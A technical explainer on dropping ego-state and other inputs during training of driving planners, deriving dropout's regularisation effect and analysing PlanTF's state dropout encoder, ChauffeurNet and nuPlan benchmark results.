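PlanTF's state dropout encoder applies an older technique, dropout, to the ego state. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) switches off randomly chosen units of a neural network at each training step, so that no unit can depend on any other particular unit being present. The units can be internal or, as in PlanTF, inputs. In a linear model, the more often training drops an input, the less weight the model gives it. The same need not hold for a neural network, which may be able to detect when an input is missing and rely on it fully the rest of the time.

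### The penalty in linear regression

Take a model that predicts a number $y_i$, such as the driver's next acceleration, as a weighted sum of inputs, $w\cdot x_i=\sum_j w_j x_{ij}$. At each training step, dropout replaces every input with

$$\tilde x_{ij}=\frac{\xi_{ij}}{1-p}\,x_{ij},\qquad \xi_{ij}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{with probability } p\\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-p.\end{cases}$$

Dividing by $1-p$ enlarges the surviving inputs just enough to keep the average of $\tilde x_{ij}$ at $x_{ij}$. The variance of $\tilde x_{ij}$ is $x_{ij}^2\,p/(1-p)$. Because the draws are independent, the variance of the whole prediction is the sum of the separate variances, each multiplied by $w_j^2$. The expected squared error of a random prediction equals the squared error of its average plus its variance, so

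$$\mathbb{E}\sum_i\left(y_i-w\cdot\tilde x_i\right)^2=\sum_i\left(y_i-w\cdot x_i\right)^2+\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2\,\lVert X_j\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert X_j\rVert^2=\sum_i x_{ij}^2$ is the squared norm of input $j$ over the training set. On average, then, dropout is ordinary regression plus a penalty on large weights.

Srivastava and colleagues derive this penalty without scaling up the inputs that are kept, and absorb the missing factor into the weights afterwards. Their $p$ is the probability of keeping an input, so their penalty has the factor $(1-p)/p$. In *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) obtain the same penalty as a special case of a formula that also covers classification.

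The penalty depends on $w_jx_{ij}$, the amount that input $j$ contributes to the prediction. Measuring speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second makes the input 3.6 times larger and the weight 3.6 times smaller, and the penalty stays the same. The usual penalty on squared weights alone would change. Squaring also makes concentration expensive. If two inputs are identical, giving each a weight of 0.5 costs half as much as giving one of them a weight of 1, although the predictions are the same. (When training drops a group of inputs together, the penalty applies to their combined contribution, and this saving disappears within the group.)

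### Speed and a noisy scene cue

Suppose the target is a signal with mean zero and variance 1. The speed input reports it exactly. A scene cue, such as the distance to a stop line, reports it with added noise of variance 0.25. Training drops speed with probability $p$ and never drops the scene cue. With weights $w_s$ for the scene and $w_v$ for speed, and $c=p/(1-p)$, the expected error is

$$(1-w_s-w_v)^2+0.25\,w_s^2+c\,w_v^2 .$$

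Setting both derivatives to zero gives

$$w_s=\frac{4c}{1+5c},\qquad w_v=\frac{1}{1+5c}.$$

| Drop rate $p$ | Scene weight | Speed weight | Error with both inputs | Error with speed missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Without dropout, the model gives the scene cue no weight, because speed is a perfect predictor. As $p$ rises, weight moves from speed to the scene cue. The model becomes more accurate when speed is missing, but less accurate when speed is available, because it has replaced an exact input with a noisy one. The two weights are equal, at 0.44, when $p$ is 0.2, the rate Srivastava and colleagues call typical for real-valued inputs. When $p$ is 0.75, the rate PlanTF uses, speed has almost no weight.

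The planner shifts its reliance to the scene only because training never drops the scene input. If training dropped both inputs half the time, the weights would be 0.25 for the scene and 0.375 for speed. Whenever both inputs are dropped at the same rate, both weights shrink and speed keeps the larger one. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance which inputs they want the planner to rely on.

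How much accuracy the model loses depends on how good the remaining inputs are. If the scene cue had no noise, even a very small $p$ would move all the weight to it, and the model would lose no accuracy. In real driving, the scene rarely determines the human's action so precisely. Two drivers may brake for the same light at different moments, and the car's current deceleration then helps show which kind of driver is at the wheel.

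A smaller speed weight should help once the model drives. Suppose the correct action stays at $y$ and each action becomes the next speed input. Leaving out the noise, the action at step $t$ is

$$a_t=w_s\,y+w_v\,a_{t-1}.$$

With no dropout, this reduces to $a_t=a_{t-1}$, so any error persists, as it does for the planner that brakes too gently at the red light. With $p=0.25$, the distance from the final action shrinks to 0.375 of its size at each step, so about 5 per cent of it is left after three steps. The final action is $w_s y/(1-w_v)$, which equals $0.8y$ for every positive $p$, so a higher drop rate only makes the correction faster. The model ends up reacting somewhat weakly because its scene cue is noisy, but it does correct its errors.

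### Preparing for the worst deletion

Random removal prepares a model for average losses. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, instead train a linear classifier against an adversary who can delete any $K$ inputs from each example, setting them to zero. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the classifier has to put $w\cdot x$ on the correct side of zero by a margin of at least 1. The worst-case loss for one example is

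$$\max\left(0,\;1-y\,w\cdot x+s\right),\qquad s=\text{sum of the } K \text{ largest values of } y\,w_jx_j .$$

The adversary removes the inputs that contribute most to the correct answer, so the classifier can reduce $s$ only by relying less on its strongest inputs. The number of possible deletions is enormous, but Globerson and Roweis show that training is still a quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently.

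Globerson and Roweis compared this method with an ordinary support vector machine, which uses the same loss without the adversary. On artificial data with 20 inputs, one much more informative than the rest, the ordinary classifier's error rose as that input was missing more often from the test data, while the robust classifier's error stayed roughly constant. The robust classifier also lost less accuracy at telling pairs of handwritten digits apart when up to 150 of the 784 pixels were deleted from the test images. The digit comparisons used small training sets of 50 images per digit, and they chose $K$ using held-out images with the same number of deletions as the test images. On a public set of spam emails, the robust classifier did better even with no deletions. They suggest that the data may have changed over time or that the ordinary classifier may have overfitted.

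A model can cope without an input and still rely on it when it is present. In the two-cue example, suppose an adversary can delete speed from every scene or leave it everywhere, and the model minimises the larger of the two squared errors. The best scene weight is then 0.8, but the speed weight can be anything from 0 to 0.4. A model with a speed weight of 0.4 is as well protected against a missing speed as one that ignores speed, but less well protected against a false one, because each unit of error in the speed reading moves its prediction by 0.4.

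### Confident predictions in classification

The penalty already behaves differently when the model predicts a probability, as a planner does if it chooses between stopping and going. For logistic regression, Wager and colleagues approximate the penalty as

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)\sum_j x_{ij}^2\,w_j^2,$$

where $q_i$ is the predicted probability for example $i$. The factor $q_i(1-q_i)$ is 0.25 for an undecided model and 0.09 for one that is 90 per cent sure. An input can therefore earn a large weight cheaply if the model is confident whenever that input is active.

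Randomly removing inputs, or dropout, helps when an input is rare but informative. In a simulation by Wager and colleagues, all the signal came from 50 inputs, each active 4 per cent of the time, and another 1,000 inputs were irrelevant. On test cases where some of the rare inputs were active, accuracy was 0.73 with dropout and 0.66 with the ordinary penalty on squared weights.

The penalty could be weak for a shortcut such as the current speed, because speed allows very confident predictions in most recorded driving. How weak is uncertain, since the approximation understates the penalty for very confident predictions. However, *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) shows that the exact penalty in linear classification can also fall as a weight grows, and that in some cases it stays bounded however large the weights become.

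### When missing inputs are recognisable

A flexible network has a more complete way around the penalty. Let the mask $m$ record which inputs are present, with $m_j=1$ for a surviving input and 0 for a missing one. Give the network $f$ both the surviving inputs, at their normal values, and the mask. If training draws masks independently of the scene and the human's action, the expected loss is

$$\sum_m P(m)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(f(x\odot m,\,m),\,y\big)\right],$$

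where $x\odot m$ sets the missing inputs to zero and $\ell$ is the loss for one example. Because the network receives the mask, a sufficiently flexible one can produce unrelated outputs under different masks, and training can minimise each term of the sum separately. For squared error, the best output under each mask is the mean of $y$ given the inputs that are present. (For the absolute error common in planning, it is the median.) When all inputs are present, this is exactly the best prediction of a network trained without dropout. The drop rate changes how much each term counts but not where its minimum lies.

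*Explaining by Removing* (2020), a study of methods that explain predictions by removing inputs, includes this proof. The independence condition matters in practice because if engineers dropped speed mainly in braking scenes, for example, a missing speed value would predict braking.

In the two-cue example, a network that receives the mask would use weights of 0.8 on the scene and 0 on speed when speed is missing, and 0 on the scene and 1 on speed when it is present. With both inputs, it would be perfectly accurate at any drop rate below 1, and it would rely on speed as heavily as a model trained without dropout. The linear model changed its behaviour only because it had to use the same weights in both situations.

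The network doesn't need an explicit mask if it can tell from the replacement value that an input is missing. *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) shows that, given unlimited data, filling in missing values leads to optimal predictions as long as the model can almost always work out which values were missing. If zero replaces missing speeds, a zero could also be a stationary car's reading, but this ambiguity affects only the predictions at zero. Any other speed must be a real reading, so a flexible network can still rely on it fully while the car is moving.

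Experiments with missing inputs fit this account. *Knockout* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained single networks to handle any combination of missing inputs by randomly replacing inputs with recognisable placeholder values. One network, which outlined brain tumours from four types of scan, was more accurate than an ordinary network whenever scans were missing and equally accurate when all four were present. Another, which detected prostate cancer from three types of scan, had an F1 score of 0.688 with all inputs present, compared with 0.673 for a network trained without random replacement. That difference is about the size of the variation between runs. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the networks relied on the inputs equally, but those trained with random replacement evidently did not have to stop using informative inputs in order to learn to work without them.

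### Where a benefit could still come from

The argument about masks establishes the best prediction only for input combinations that occur in the training data. In the red-light example, extrapolating the car's deceleration and planning a stop at the line give the same trajectory for every such combination, so both are optimal. Their trajectories differ only once the planner drives the car. Dropout may influence which method the network learns, through the parameters the network shares between masks, its limited capacity or the course of training.

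Randomly removing inputs during training can also affect how the network handles scenes with all inputs present, most obviously through shared parameters. When speed and acceleration are missing, the network has to detect the traffic light and the stop line to predict braking. The same layers process scenes with and without speed and acceleration, so the features they learn are available in every scene. This makes it easier for the network to use the light when speed is present, though it can still rely on speed instead.

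A network too small to learn a separate solution for each mask has to compromise between them, so it behaves more like the linear model. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their method may be less effective with small networks or limited data, because their theory assumes a very flexible network and a very large training set. This shortfall could help an engineer who is trying to reduce a model's reliance on speed.

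The course of training matters because a strong shortcut removes the incentive to learn anything else. In the two-cue example without dropout, the derivative of the error with respect to the scene weight is

$$-2(1-w_s-w_v)+0.5\,w_s .$$

Once the speed weight reaches 1 with the scene weight at 0, the derivative of the loss with respect to the scene weight is zero, and training stops improving that weight. On an example without speed, the same derivative is $-2$, so training strongly increases the scene weight. In a deep network, the gradient from such examples also reaches the layers that extract information from the map and the traffic lights, which might otherwise stay poorly trained.

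Dropout also makes each training update noisier, and this noise has its own effects. In experiments on language models, *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (2020) replaced dropout with an explicit penalty and recovered only part of its benefit. Adding suitable noise to the updates recovered the rest. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (2025) finds that in very wide two-layer networks, dropout's penalty effect remains only when the learning rate is small and the share of units kept shrinks in proportion to one over the width. Both papers study dropout inside networks rather than on a few inputs, but their results are a reason not to apply the linear formula to a planner.

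### Dropping tokens from attention

When training drops a channel's embedding, or token, from PlanTF's attention module, the weights on the other channels increase to compensate. In the linear model, a missing input contributes zero, and the weight on each remaining input does not depend on which others are missing.

If training drops only channel $i$, with probability $p$, the module's average output is a mixture of $h$ and $h_{-i}$, its outputs with and without that channel:

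$$(1-p)\,h+p\,h_{-i}=h-p\,\alpha_i\,(v_i-h_{-i}).$$

In the linear model, scaling up the remaining inputs kept the average output equal to the full output. With token dropping, the average moves towards the other channels, and channel $i$ has an average weight of only $(1-p)\alpha_i$ during training. If speed has an attention weight of 0.8 and training drops it with probability 0.75, its average weight is 0.2. When the planner drives, no channel is missing and the weight is 0.8. Token dropping therefore has no built-in correction to make the planner in use resemble the average planner in training.

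Removing one channel also changes how much the others count. In the earlier six-channel example, steering counts five times as much when speed is missing. Training can make the output less sensitive to the removal of speed by lowering speed's attention weight or by bringing its value vector closer to the average of the other channels' value vectors.

Dropping the speed token also differs from setting speed to zero, because a stationary car still has a speed token. This avoids confusing a missing speed with a speed of zero, which suits a planner that has to cope with a failed sensor. But it may also make the missing channel easier to recognise. Because of the positional encodings, the output usually contains some information about which channels were present. If later layers can use that information, the planner can learn to drive one way when speed is missing and another way when it is present,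 and still depend on speed as much as before whenever it is present.

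## Dropping the vehicle's own motion state during training

Five years before PlanTF, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) at the self-driving company Waymo randomly removed a planner's motion inputs during training. The planner in *ChauffeurNet* takes top-down images showing the road map, traffic lights, speed limits, the route, other road users and the car itself. One image marks the car's positions over the past eight seconds as dots 0.2 seconds apart. The network has no separate speed input, so the spacing of these dots is its only direct evidence of the car's speed.

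The trail makes extrapolation easy because the dots get closer together as a car slows. Bansal and colleagues point out that a network may learn to stop at a stop sign only when the trail already shows the car slowing down, and so never stop at one when it drives. They therefore erased the trail, except for the dot at the current position, in half of the training examples. The network then had to predict the car's motion from the rest of the scene.

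Erasing the trail also removes information needed to plan well. In one example without a trail, the network's prediction of the car's next position spreads out along the direction of travel, because the scene fits many speeds.

Every version of ChauffeurNet in the experiments used past-motion dropout, including the simplest, which learned by imitation alone. In simulation, all of them handled stop signs, red lights and lane following well, with each situation tested in 20 scenarios. Past-motion dropout should have this effect, but Bansal and colleagues report no version without it, so its own contribution is unknown. Dropout was not enough for the planner to learn to correct its position. In 20 scenarios that started the car off the lane centre as it approached a curve, the simplest version never recovered. Versions also trained on perturbed trajectories, in which the car leaves its path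 and returns, recovered in at least half of them.

Bansal and colleagues also tested the final version in simulation, using 20 scenarios with and without a stop sign and 20 with and without other vehicles. The planner behaved correctly in all of them, so it was responding to the signs and vehicles and not only to its own slowing. This version was also trained with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, which may have contributed to this result.

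ChauffeurNet's "imitation dropout" is a separate technique that removes terms from the loss and leaves the inputs alone. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=w_{\text{imit}}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}_{\text{imit}}}\ell+w_{\text{env}}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}_{\text{env}}}\ell,$$

where the terms in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{imit}}$ compare the plan with the human's driving and those in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{env}}$ include the penalties for collisions and leaving the road. For each example, imitation dropout sets $w_{\text{imit}}$ to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Bansal and colleagues compared it with a constant weight of 0.5, which has the same average. With imitation dropout, the car hit a parked vehicle in 10 per cent of the scenarios designed to test this, compared with about half for the constant weight. The constant weight did better when the car approached a slow vehicle at high speed. Imitation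 dropout gives the network less reason to copy the human on some examples, but the trail stays in the input as often as before.

### How PlanTF's encoder works

PlanTF does not take past motion as input and instead applies dropout to the current ego state. Cheng and colleagues' state dropout encoder (SDE) embeds each of the state's six channels (two position coordinates, heading, speed, acceleration and steering angle) as a separate token.

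During training, the encoder deletes each of the speed, acceleration and steering tokens with probability 0.75. It always keeps the position and heading tokens. A learned query then combines the remaining tokens into a single ego vector, which joins the tokens for the map and the other road users in PlanTF's main transformer. When the planner drives, the encoder keeps all the tokens.

Position and heading carry little information in PlanTF's car-centred coordinates, so when training hides all three motion channels, the network has to plan from the map and the surrounding traffic. If the encoder deletes each token independently, as Cheng and colleagues' description suggests, the drop rate determines how often this happens:

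| Motion channels present | Drop rate 0.25 | Drop rate 0.5 | Drop rate 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 12.5% | 42.2% |
| One | 14.1% | 37.5% | 42.2% |
| Two | 42.2% | 37.5% | 14.1% |
| All three | 42.2% | 12.5% | 1.6% |

At PlanTF's dropout rate of 0.75, only one training example in 64 contains the full ego state, which the planner always receives when it drives. Training makes 25 passes over a million frames, so about 390,000 examples still contain the full state. That may be enough for the network to learn a separate response to the full state, which could still depend heavily on speed. Theory doesn't rule this out, so the evidence for the SDE has to come from experiments.

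### Scores with and without the encoder

Cheng and colleagues trained the five-channel planner, which lacks the steering angle, and the six-channel planner with and without the SDE. The pose-only planner is a useful comparison because it avoids the shortcut by leaving out the motion channels.

| Planner | Random: OLS | NR-CLS | R-CLS | Hard: OLS | NR-CLS | R-CLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose only | 81.13 | 85.99 | 79.38 | 71.43 | 68.44 | 63.14 |
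| Five channels | 87.71 | 81.76 | 74.51 | 84.54 | 68.67 | 54.91 |
| Five channels + SDE | 88.80 | 86.73 | 75.75 | 84.29 | 71.28 | 61.88 |
| Six channels | 88.55 | 83.19 | 74.79 | 85.89 | 67.57 | 58.99 |
| Six channels + SDE | 87.07 | 86.48 | 80.59 | 83.32 | 72.68 | 61.70 |

With six channels, the SDE raises NR-CLS on Test14-random from 83.19 to 86.48 and R-CLS from 74.79 to 80.59, while OLS falls from 88.55 to 87.07. On Test14-hard, both closed-loop scores also rise, and OLS falls by 2.57 points. The lower OLS is not a concern, because a planner that extrapolates less should lose a little open-loop accuracy. With five channels, all four closed-loop scores rise too. The average closed-loop gain across both planners is 4.1 points.

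Cheng and colleagues also claim that the SDE planners score better in closed loop than the pose-only planner, but this is true in only five of the eight comparisons. The pose-only planner has a higher R-CLS on Test14-hard than both SDE planners (63.14 against 61.88 and 61.70), and it beats the five-channel SDE planner on Test14-random with reactive traffic (79.38 against 75.75). Most of these gaps are too small to matter. The SDE's clear advantage is in OLS, where the six-channel version leads by 6 points on Test14-random and 12 on Test14-hard. In closed loop, the SDE mostly undoes the harm from the motion channels, and there is little sign that it makes them an advantage.

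The comparison with rule-based planners needs a similar correction. Cheng and colleagues call PlanTF the only learned planner in their comparison to surpass IDM, a simple car-following planner. But on Test14-hard with reactive traffic, IDM scores 62.26, slightly more than PlanTF, and PDM-Closed scores 75.18. PlanTF has the highest NR-CLS on Test14-hard, at 72.68 against 65.07 for PDM-Closed, but that test set consists of scenarios on which PDM-Closed did badly, which partly explains its low score.

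### A replication

The 2026 manuscript *CAR Planner*, which proposes limiting attention as an alternative to the SDE, reports its own scores for PlanTF and for a "Base" planner without dropout. Both use the same attention encoder, so the comparison isolates the random deletion of tokens. Cheng and colleagues do not say whether their planners without the SDE have an attention encoder, so their gains might include some effect of the encoder. The replication also used 20 passes over the training data instead of 25, and batches of 32 examples instead of 128.

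The table gives the change in each closed-loop score from adding the SDE.

| Comparison | Random: NR-CLS | R-CLS | Hard: NR-CLS | R-CLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, five channels | +4.97 | +1.24 | +2.61 | +6.97 |
| Cheng and colleagues, six channels | +3.29 | +5.80 | +5.11 | +2.71 |
| *CAR Planner*, five channels | +6.02 | −0.95 | +5.37 | +7.04 |
| *CAR Planner*, six channels | +5.22 | +4.88 | +4.73 | +6.72 |

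Fifteen of the sixteen changes are positive, and the average gain in the replication is 4.9 points. The exception is the comparison in which Cheng and colleagues found their smallest gain. The changes come from only four pairs of planners, so they are less independent than sixteen separate experiments. They are still good evidence that the SDE improves closed-loop driving in nuPlan, especially because they come from researchers promoting a rival method.

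In the replication, the planner with the SDE also scores higher on Test14-hard with reactive traffic mainly because it makes more progress. The SDE raises the six-channel planner's progress score from 72.79 to 84.55 and its comfort score from 88.23 to 93.01. Its time-to-collision score is almost unchanged, but it collides slightly more often, and its collision score, for which higher is better, falls from 88.11 to 85.84. The gain in progress would make sense if the Base planner suffered from the copycat problem, since a planner that extrapolates from a speed of zero tends to remain stationary. The extra collisions may just reflect more driving, but these figures are not evidence that the SDE makes the planner better at avoiding other vehicles.

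### Perturbing the car's position

The SDE works well only with PlanTF's data augmentation, which perturbs the ego state in half of the training examples and keeps the human's recorded trajectory as the target. On Test14-random, Cheng and colleagues tested the perturbation with and without re-centring the scene on the perturbed car. They also tested a third step, replacing the human's trajectory with a computed recovery path.

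| Augmentation | Pose only: NR-CLS | Five channels: NR-CLS | Six channels + SDE: NR-CLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.86 | 80.67 | 77.28 |
| Perturbation | 74.28 | 79.85 | 77.70 |
| Perturbation and re-centring | 85.99 | 81.76 | 86.48 |
| Both, with a computed path | 81.35 | 82.10 | 82.95 |

Without augmentation, the SDE planner scores 77.28, about 3 points less than the five-channel planner without an SDE. Perturbation and re-centring together add 9 points to the SDE planner's score but only 1 point to the five-channel planner's. The SDE planner's reactive score also rises by 6.5 points, from 74.10 to 80.59, while the five-channel planner's gains almost nothing.

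Perturbation without re-centring has little effect on any of the three. Cheng and colleagues conclude that training inputs have to resemble test inputs. One likely problem is that the network can recognise perturbed examples by the car's non-zero position. When the planner drives, the car's position is always zero, so the network may never apply what it learned from those examples. With re-centring, the car stays at the origin and the lane moves to one side, as it would if the car had drifted.

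The SDE probably makes the augmentation effective by discouraging extrapolation. Hiding the motion channels makes the lane more useful for predicting the trajectory, and the planner then learns from the perturbed examples to steer back towards the lane. The experiment can't fully separate the two effects, because it doesn't include a six-channel planner with neither the SDE nor augmentation.

The computed path lowers the SDE planner's score by 3.5 points. Cheng and colleagues suggest that such paths do not resemble human driving and that the controller can correct small deviations without these paths.

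### The drop rate

Cheng and colleagues also varied the drop rate of the six-channel planner, again on Test14-random.

| Drop rate | OLS | NR-CLS | R-CLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 88.33 | 77.28 | 74.10 |
| 0.25 | 89.11 | 81.70 | 78.44 |
| 0.5 | 89.12 | 83.71 | 77.52 |
| 0.75 | 87.07 | 86.48 | 80.59 |

The baseline for dropout's apparent gain of more than 9 points in NR-CLS is doubtful. All three scores in the first row match, to two decimal places, those of the planner with the SDE and no augmentation. They almost certainly come from the same training run, which one of the two tables must label incorrectly or incompletely. If that run had no augmentation, the first row reflects the removal of augmentation as well as any effect of removing dropout.

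A fairer baseline is the six-channel planner with augmentation and no SDE, which scores 83.19 on NR-CLS and 74.79 on R-CLS. Compared with that planner, a drop rate of 0.25 lowers NR-CLS by 1.5 points, 0.5 makes almost no difference, and 0.75 adds 3.3. R-CLS is higher at all three rates, by 2.7 to 5.8 points. Choosing 0.75 looks reasonable, but the evidence that scores rise steadily with the drop rate is weaker than it appears from the table.

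A drop rate of 1 would hide the motion channels in every training example, which amounts to training the pose-only planner. That planner scores 85.99 on NR-CLS and 79.38 on R-CLS, close to the results at a drop rate of 0.75, but its OLS is 6 points lower, meaning its plans match the human's much less closely. Cheng and colleagues did not report results for rates between 0.75 and 1.

### Sensitivity to the steering angle

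Cheng and colleagues also tested the planner's sensitivity to its motion channels, because higher scores don't prove that it depends less on them. In a left turn, they raised the steering-angle input from 0.15 to 0.5 radians and left the rest of the scene unchanged. The six-channel planner without the SDE then planned a path that left the road, and adding the SDE made its plan less sensitive to the change.

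This is a large change. A car with a 3-metre wheelbase turns with a radius of about 20 metres when its wheels are held at 0.15 radians, and about 5.5 metres at 0.5 radians. Some response is appropriate, since a car with its wheels turned that far would initially turn sharply. But a planner that uses the map properly should then straighten the wheels and stay on the road.

Cheng and colleagues also calculated how much the planned endpoint shifts with small changes in the initial motion state. These gradients were smaller with the SDE. All six channels were present in this test, so the result is evidence that the SDE makes the planner rely less on the motion channels even when they are available, rather than only teaching it to manage without them.

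However, the evidence is limited. The steering test covers a single scene, and the paper gives no numerical summary of the gradients over a test set. The gradients also concern the end of the plan, which nuPlan's controller never uses. And a planner can become less sensitive to its own motion without becoming more sensitive to traffic lights or other vehicles. Li and colleagues multiplied VAD's speed input by 0.5 or 1.5 on nuScenes. Doing the same throughout Test14 would show much more clearly how far the SDE reduces dependence, but Cheng and colleagues do not report such a test.

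### How much PlanTF's scores vary

Later papers report PlanTF's scores on the same test sets, which helps show how large a difference must be to matter.

| Source | Val14: NR-CLS | R-CLS | Random: NR-CLS | R-CLS | Hard: NR-CLS | R-CLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 84.83 | 76.78 | 86.48 | 80.59 | 72.68 | 61.70 |
| *DriveMLP* | 84.27 | 76.95 | 85.62 | 79.58 | 69.70 | 61.61 |
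| *CAR Planner* | – | – | 85.23 | 79.36 | 70.03 | 59.83 |

*MDG* (2025) lists the same scores as *DriveMLP* for Val14 and Test14-random (which both papers call Test14). *Shift & Drift* (2026) also lists the same Val14 scores. Independent training runs are unlikely to agree to two decimal places, so these papers probably copied the numbers from a common source. They count as one reproduction at most.

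The scores differ by less than 1 point on Val14, by about 1.2 points on Test14-random and by up to 3 points on Test14-hard. The differences may be larger on the Test14 sets partly because they have fewer scenarios. Each has 280, about a quarter as many as Val14, so one scenario that drops from a perfect score to zero lowers the average by 0.36 points. Eight or nine such drops would produce a 3-point difference.

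Scores for planners without the SDE vary even more. On Test14-hard with reactive traffic, the Base planner in *CAR Planner* scores 53.11, almost 6 points below the higher of the two scores Cheng and colleagues report for the six-channel planner. The apparent benefit of the SDE therefore depends on the baseline. On Test14-random, the six-channel planner gains 5.80 points in R-CLS over one of Cheng and colleagues' baselines and 3.07 over the other.

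Neither paper reports training runs with different random seeds, so these ranges are only a rough guide to the noise. It still seems reasonable to treat gaps of up to 3 points on Test14 as ties, but on Test14-hard with reactive traffic, even a 5-point gap may be noise. By this standard, most differences between the SDE planners and the pose-only planner are ties. The gain over planners that use the motion channels without dropout is more convincing because it appears in both sets of experiments, though its size is uncertain.

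### What later planners do with the motion channels

Some later planners have kept the SDE. *Pluto* (Cheng, Chen and Chen, 2024) describes a planner that uses only the current ego state, encodes it with an SDE and perturbs it during training. PLUTO also adds a new trajectory decoder, additional loss terms and contrastive training, so its scores do not isolate the SDE's contribution. *DriveMLP* reports Val14 scores of 88.89 on NR-CLS and 78.11 on R-CLS for PLUTO without its rule-based trajectory selection, compared with 84.27 and 76.95 for PlanTF. On Test14-hard with reactive traffic, this version of PLUTO scores 59.74, slightly below PlanTF's 61.61.

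Diffusion Planner leaves out the extra motion channels. *DriveMLP* reports that adding ego-state inputs to Diffusion Planner lowers its closed-loop performance by about 10 points. The standard version scores 89.87 and 82.80 on Val14, well above PlanTF, so a planner can do very well in nuPlan without these inputs. However, the two planners have very different architectures. *DriveMLP* also gives no result for Diffusion Planner with dropout on the added inputs, so it is unclear whether an SDE would have prevented the loss.

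The planner in *DriveMLP* uses speed, acceleration, steering angle and yaw rate (how fast the car's heading changes) without dropping any of them. It learns by driving in simulation, where these inputs improve its performance.

A planner with an SDE can still do poorly outside the conditions it was trained on. *Shift & Drift* tests planners, without retraining them, on scenarios from cities that are not in nuPlan. PlanTF's score falls from 84.27 on Val14 to 34.00 in the new cities with non-reactive traffic, and from 76.95 to 49.44 with reactive traffic. Its main weakness in the non-reactive test is making too little progress, for which it scores 52.36, compared with 86.04 for avoiding collisions. Other planners' non-reactive scores also drop, from 92.84 to 48.07 for the rule-based PDM-Closed and from 89.87 to 37.49 for Diffusion Planner. Replaying the human driver's trajectory still scores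 90.71, so the scenarios are not impossibly hard.

Hiding the ego vehicle's motion also does not remove other shortcuts. Cheng, Chen and Chen give the example of a planner that slows because nearby vehicles are slowing, without responding to the red light ahead. The SDE cannot prevent this because it never hides the other vehicles.

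## Dropping objects, other road users and whole sensors

The state dropout encoder of Cheng and colleagues hides a motion channel by removing a single token. A vehicle in a camera image covers hundreds of pixels, so it is harder to hide. If training hides each pixel independently half the time, enough of the vehicle nearly always remains for the network to recognise it, and the training does little to reduce the network's reliance on it. Methods for images, other road users and sensors therefore hide a whole group of related inputs at once.

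The dropout penalty in linear regression shows how much it matters which inputs are dropped together. Suppose that in the example with speed and a noisy scene cue, speed arrives as 100 identical inputs, each dropped independently. The model can split speed's weight equally among them, which cuts the penalty on speed to a hundredth. With a drop rate of 0.5, the combined weight on speed is then 0.95, compared with 0.17 when speed is a single input. If training drops all 100 copies together, the combined weight is 0.17 again.

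### When training hides something that matters

Hiding whole objects creates a new risk. Suppose a driver brakes for a pedestrian at a crossing, and training deletes the pedestrian but keeps the driver's braking as the target. The planner then learns to brake at an empty crossing. Let $r$ be the share of recordings at such crossings with a pedestrian present, and let training delete the pedestrian with probability $p$. Among the examples in which the crossing looks empty, the share with braking as the target is

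$$s=\frac{rp}{1-r+rp}.$$

If half the recordings contain a pedestrian and training deletes half of these pedestrians, $s$ is one third. A network that minimises squared error would brake at a third of the usual strength at every empty crossing. With absolute error, which is common in planning, the best output is the median target, so the wrong targets have no effect until $s$ exceeds one half, and then the planner brakes fully. For example, $s$ exceeds one half when $r$ is 0.6 and $p$ is 0.75.

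The calculation assumes that the deletion leaves no trace. If the network can tell that something is missing, it can brake for missing pedestrians in training and still drive normally past crossings that really are empty. But recognisable gaps also let a network keep relying on a shortcut whenever nothing is missing, as with the motion channels. Deleting objects without a trace avoids that loophole, but it is only safe for objects that the human driver was not responding to. (PlanTF's encoder largely avoids the problem of wrong targets, because every car has a speed and a scene without a speed token does not look like an ordinary scene.)

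### Training under every mask and choosing one

de Haan and colleagues use random masks to train many policies at once and then choose the best. They describe each observation by $n$ factors. A mask $G$ has one binary entry per factor, which is 1 if the policy may use that factor. A single network $f_\phi$ receives both the masked factors and the mask,

$$\pi_G(X)=f_\phi\big([X\odot G,\;G]\big),$$

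and training draws $G$ uniformly from all $2^n$ possibilities. Because the network receives the mask, it can learn a different policy for each one, as this method requires. One of the masks keeps exactly the factors that cause the expert's actions and hides the rest, and the remaining task is to find it.

The first way to find it is by trial. The algorithm picks a mask, runs the corresponding policy for a whole episode and records the total reward. It then fits a linear model that predicts reward from the mask's entries, and draws the next mask with probability

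$$p(G)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_iG_i\Big),$$

where $w_i$ is the estimated benefit of letting the policy use factor $i$. After a set number of episodes, it keeps the most probable mask. Thirty factors allow about a billion masks, but the linear model needs only one weight per factor and a constant. The price is that it cannot represent two factors that are useful only in combination.

The second way is to ask the expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most. The algorithm picks these from situations it collects by running a mixture of the policies. It then favours the masks whose policies agree with the expert's answers.

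de Haan and colleagues tested both on two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games, Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In each, they added the expert's previous action to the observation as a known nuisance variable. In the games it appeared as a number on the screen, and a separate network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 factors. Trial runs found the correct mask in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes. In Pong and UpNDown, the chosen policy did as well as one trained on compressed images without the number.

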